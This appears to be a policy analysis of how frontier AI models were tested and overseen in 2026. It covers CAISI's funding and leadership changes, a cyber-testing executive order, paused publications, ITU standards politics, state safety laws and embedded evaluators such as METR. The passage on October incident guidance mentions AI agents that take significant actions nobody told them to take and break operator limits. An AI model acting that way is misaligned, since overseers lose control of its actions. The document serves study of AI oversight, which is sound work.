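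By that ratio, the British institute's budget is about $80 million. The OPCW's regular budget is somewhat larger, and the IAEA spends about as much on its extra checks in Iran as CAISSI's entire budget. If a skilled employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, employing 30 would take three-quarters of CAISSI's allocation. One uplift trial with 400 volunteers, at $2,000 each, would cost another $800,000, excluding the laboratory.

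CAISI has somewhat more resources than this suggests, because it can borrow experts from the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies, and it gets some of its test items from research partners. But borrowed experts return to their own agencies in a crisis, which is probably when CAISI would need them most.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies rarely want a stronger inspector, so the request counts in CAISI's favour. But OpenAI may simply prefer one federal tester it already knows to several state auditors.

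The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Chris Fall replaced him and was in charge when three more companies signed testing agreements in May. Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

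The turnover didn't stop CAISI's technical work. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment three days before officials confirmed Fall's departure, and its joint report on Kimi K3 three days after. The turnover is a greater risk to the agreements with developers. A company that shows the government the weaknesses of an unreleased model wants to know who will see them and what that person will do, and in 2026 the person in charge changed every few months.

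### What the June order changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a second testing system alongside CAISI's, for cyber capabilities only. It gave the agencies 60 days to design a process that works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
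2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that wants to take part asks whether a model it is building is above the threshold.
4. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
5. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
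6. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The agencies must consult NIST's director when they design the process, but NIST isn't on the list of those the NSA consults about a particular model. The order doesn't authorise the government to license models or to require permission for their release. Carrying out the order also depends on available funds.

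Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They have a point, since CAISI already ran cyber tests on unreleased models. But CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, and there is good reason to keep some cyber tests secret. A benchmark built from flaws known only to the NSA would be valuable to any hacker who obtained it.

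The order leaves biological and chemical weapons out of the new benchmarks. They stay in CAISSI's mandate, but CAISSI has to pay for any work on them out of its $10 million.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. The American threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't argue that it is too high or too low, as they can with the EU's public computing threshold.

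The federation proposes bringing in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. Using these assessors would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less about political pressure, because the centres the federation names already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

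It also isn't clear who decides which results to share. Under the order, agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took this to mean that the director decides what to share (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The federation thought it meant that the director decides which models are covered. On either reading, the agencies don't have to tell the public anything.

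### What CAISI stopped publishing

The halt to CAISI's own reports came from a separate instruction, not from the order, which does not mention them. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June. According to Gizmodo, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

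On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish where possible. One reason he gave was that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

NIST has since listed five new items from the centre:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
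|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Report on a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Report on a Chinese model |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Report on a Chinese model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

The claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The pause in publishing on Chinese models ended a little over five weeks after the Journal's report. When the Associated Press story appeared, the latest model report was 52 days old. That isn't strong evidence of a new halt, because the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were 77 days apart.

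The list contains no report since June that is mainly about an American model, but CAISI hadn't been publishing such reports before the order either. Its earlier assessments covered DeepSeek and Kimi models, and the only pre-deployment test on the list is a joint one with the British institute, from when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The pause may have blocked planned reports on American models, but nobody outside the government can tell because the instruction isn't public.

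The new reports include American models for comparison but do not always name them. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names GPT-5.2 as similar to the Chinese model in overall capabilities and Opus 4.6 as similar in cyber capabilities. Six days later, the Kimi K3 report gave the results of the hacking exercise for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" only as a group. On some questions, UK AISI publishes more about American models than CAISI does. For example, it has written that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

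When CAISI tests an unreleased AI model, the developer gets the results but the public usually doesn't. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where the US government runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets national standards.

Some secrecy can be reasonable, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers. That risk is harder to contain for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies, whereas a developer can fix a closed model before the report comes out. If the aim were only to avoid helping attackers, CAISI would have more reason to withhold its findings on open-weight Chinese models than on closed ones, yet the findings on the Chinese models are the ones it publishes.

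*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, gives ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents, during training or testing, take significant actions nobody told them to take and break the limits their operator set. The ninth is to notify the government, and the tenth is to share information publicly. CAISSI would be in a better position to ask companies for such disclosures if it published more of its own findings about them.

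### Moving closer to the president

The White House became involved before the June order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

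Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence matters because CAISI can't delay a release or order a fix, so a bad result has an effect only if someone with influence reads it. An official who works near the president's advisers can get their attention quickly, and may find it easier to borrow staff from the NSA. The October guidance, which the centre wrote with the NSA and CISA, suggests that the agencies can work together when they want to.

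The money hadn't arrived by November, when the allocation was still $10 million. But that was only seven months after Lutnick's invitation, and federal budgets change slowly.

Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that it has altered a result, but officials who report to political appointees could be pressured without the published work showing it. In June 2026 the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and the influence of outside interests had already undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

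The administration has also been in open conflict with Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In June, according to the Brennan Center, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. If a centre run from the White House published a poor score for an Anthropic model, many readers would suspect a political motive, even if the test was fair. A good score for a company on better terms with the president would raise the same doubt.

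These disputes also make the voluntary agreements look less voluntary, because a developer that is free to refuse a test still has to consider what else the government might do to it.

### National influence in the ITU

No single government can tell the ITU to stop publishing, and its members worry more about who writes the standards. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) leads the work on a test system based on F.748.44. Stokel-Walker reports that Chinese institutions were prominent throughout the standards programme at the July summit. A new focus group on embodied AI, such as robots, has Chinese leaders and will meet next in Hangzhou. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, said the Chinese had planned for this and organised themselves, unlike Western companies.

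CAICT and CAISI are each tied to a government that wants its own companies to succeed, and each would help decide how to judge those companies' models. Chinese officials are likely to distrust tests led by CAISI, whose mandate includes "U.S. dominance" of AI standards, just as some Americans would distrust Chinese-led tests.

The best defence of the ITU is that a country can lead a project without controlling it. Nearly every country is a member, and any of them can hold up a draft by objecting, so China can't push a text through against American opposition. If Western governments and companies dislike the drafts, they can send their own editors. On this argument, China has influence largely because other countries have neglected the work, which they could correct fairly easily.

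The right to object gives ITU members some control over written standards, but it may give them little in practice if few of them read the drafts. Recommendation F.748.44 passed its final review without any changes. Members also approve Recommendations, not the questions and software in a test system. Whoever builds CAICT's system will make hundreds of small choices that no member state will vote on, such as which languages to include and which answers to count as wrong.

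The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission has drawn a different complaint, that neither the US nor the Chinese government belongs to it. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The two governments' absence matters less for benchmarks because the commission's task is to widen access to technology and build trust, not to write standards, and both countries are members of the ITU. But without them, the commission can't claim to speak for the governments that host most frontier developers.

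Civil society groups and academics are missing as well. They protested in an open letter that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed it, said that organisations working on the ground are the quickest to hear from people AI affects. The same gap would matter in a testing body. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI models that might be tested, have a voice on the commission, but a charity that helps abused children does not. The charity might well know of a dangerous use of chatbots that a telecoms engineer hasn't thought of.

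The ITU's wide membership also doesn't give it access to anyone's computers. Tomas Lamanauskas, its deputy secretary-general, told the summit that binding global rules were essentially unattainable in the present political climate. He expected countries to rely on national rules with effects abroad and on company policies that apply to users everywhere. If he's right, ITU tests of closed models will depend on the developers' consent for years to come, as CAISI's tests do.

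### Voluntary agreements, state laws and invited assessors

The US federal government still relies on companies' consent, though some states have gone further. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so public embarrassment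 may well deter violations more than the fine does.

Neither law provides for a government tester to examine a model. The company writes the framework, usually runs the tests, and describes any incident. The state learns what the company reports or a whistleblower reveals.

Illinois will add an outside check in 2028, when annual independent audits of large frontier developers begin under SB 315. The law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could read a developer's records to confirm that it followed its own safety framework, or could rerun a sample of the tests. Only rerunning the tests would uncover a badly designed benchmark. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, an annual audit would also cover several models that the company had already replaced.

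Some companies have voluntarily given outside assessors access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, much the same access as its own staff. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

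OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank and that the bank can't dismiss. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order the company to change anything. Its power comes mainly from its reputation. Anthropic has a reason to cooperate because customers and legislators would notice if METR left and said the company had hidden something. A small evaluator that needs the company's goodwill has less of this power than a well-known one.

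| Source of access | Can the developer refuse? | Who can redact, withhold or delay findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with CAISSI | Yes | The government decides what to publish, and White House officials paused the reports in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | The government, which keeps the benchmarks classified |
| State laws | Not lawfully | Companies write their own reports, with 72 hours for an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois adds auditors from 2028 |
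| METR at Anthropic | Yes, since Anthropic chose to admit it | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Yes, and OpenAI agrees the scope with each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

How useful a test report is depends largely on what counts as confidential. A company can fairly remove details of how it trained a model, but if it could also remove the model's score on a chemical weapons test, the report would be of little use to anyone deciding whether the model was safe. California's law is a sensible precedent because it lets companies black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish but generally requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why.
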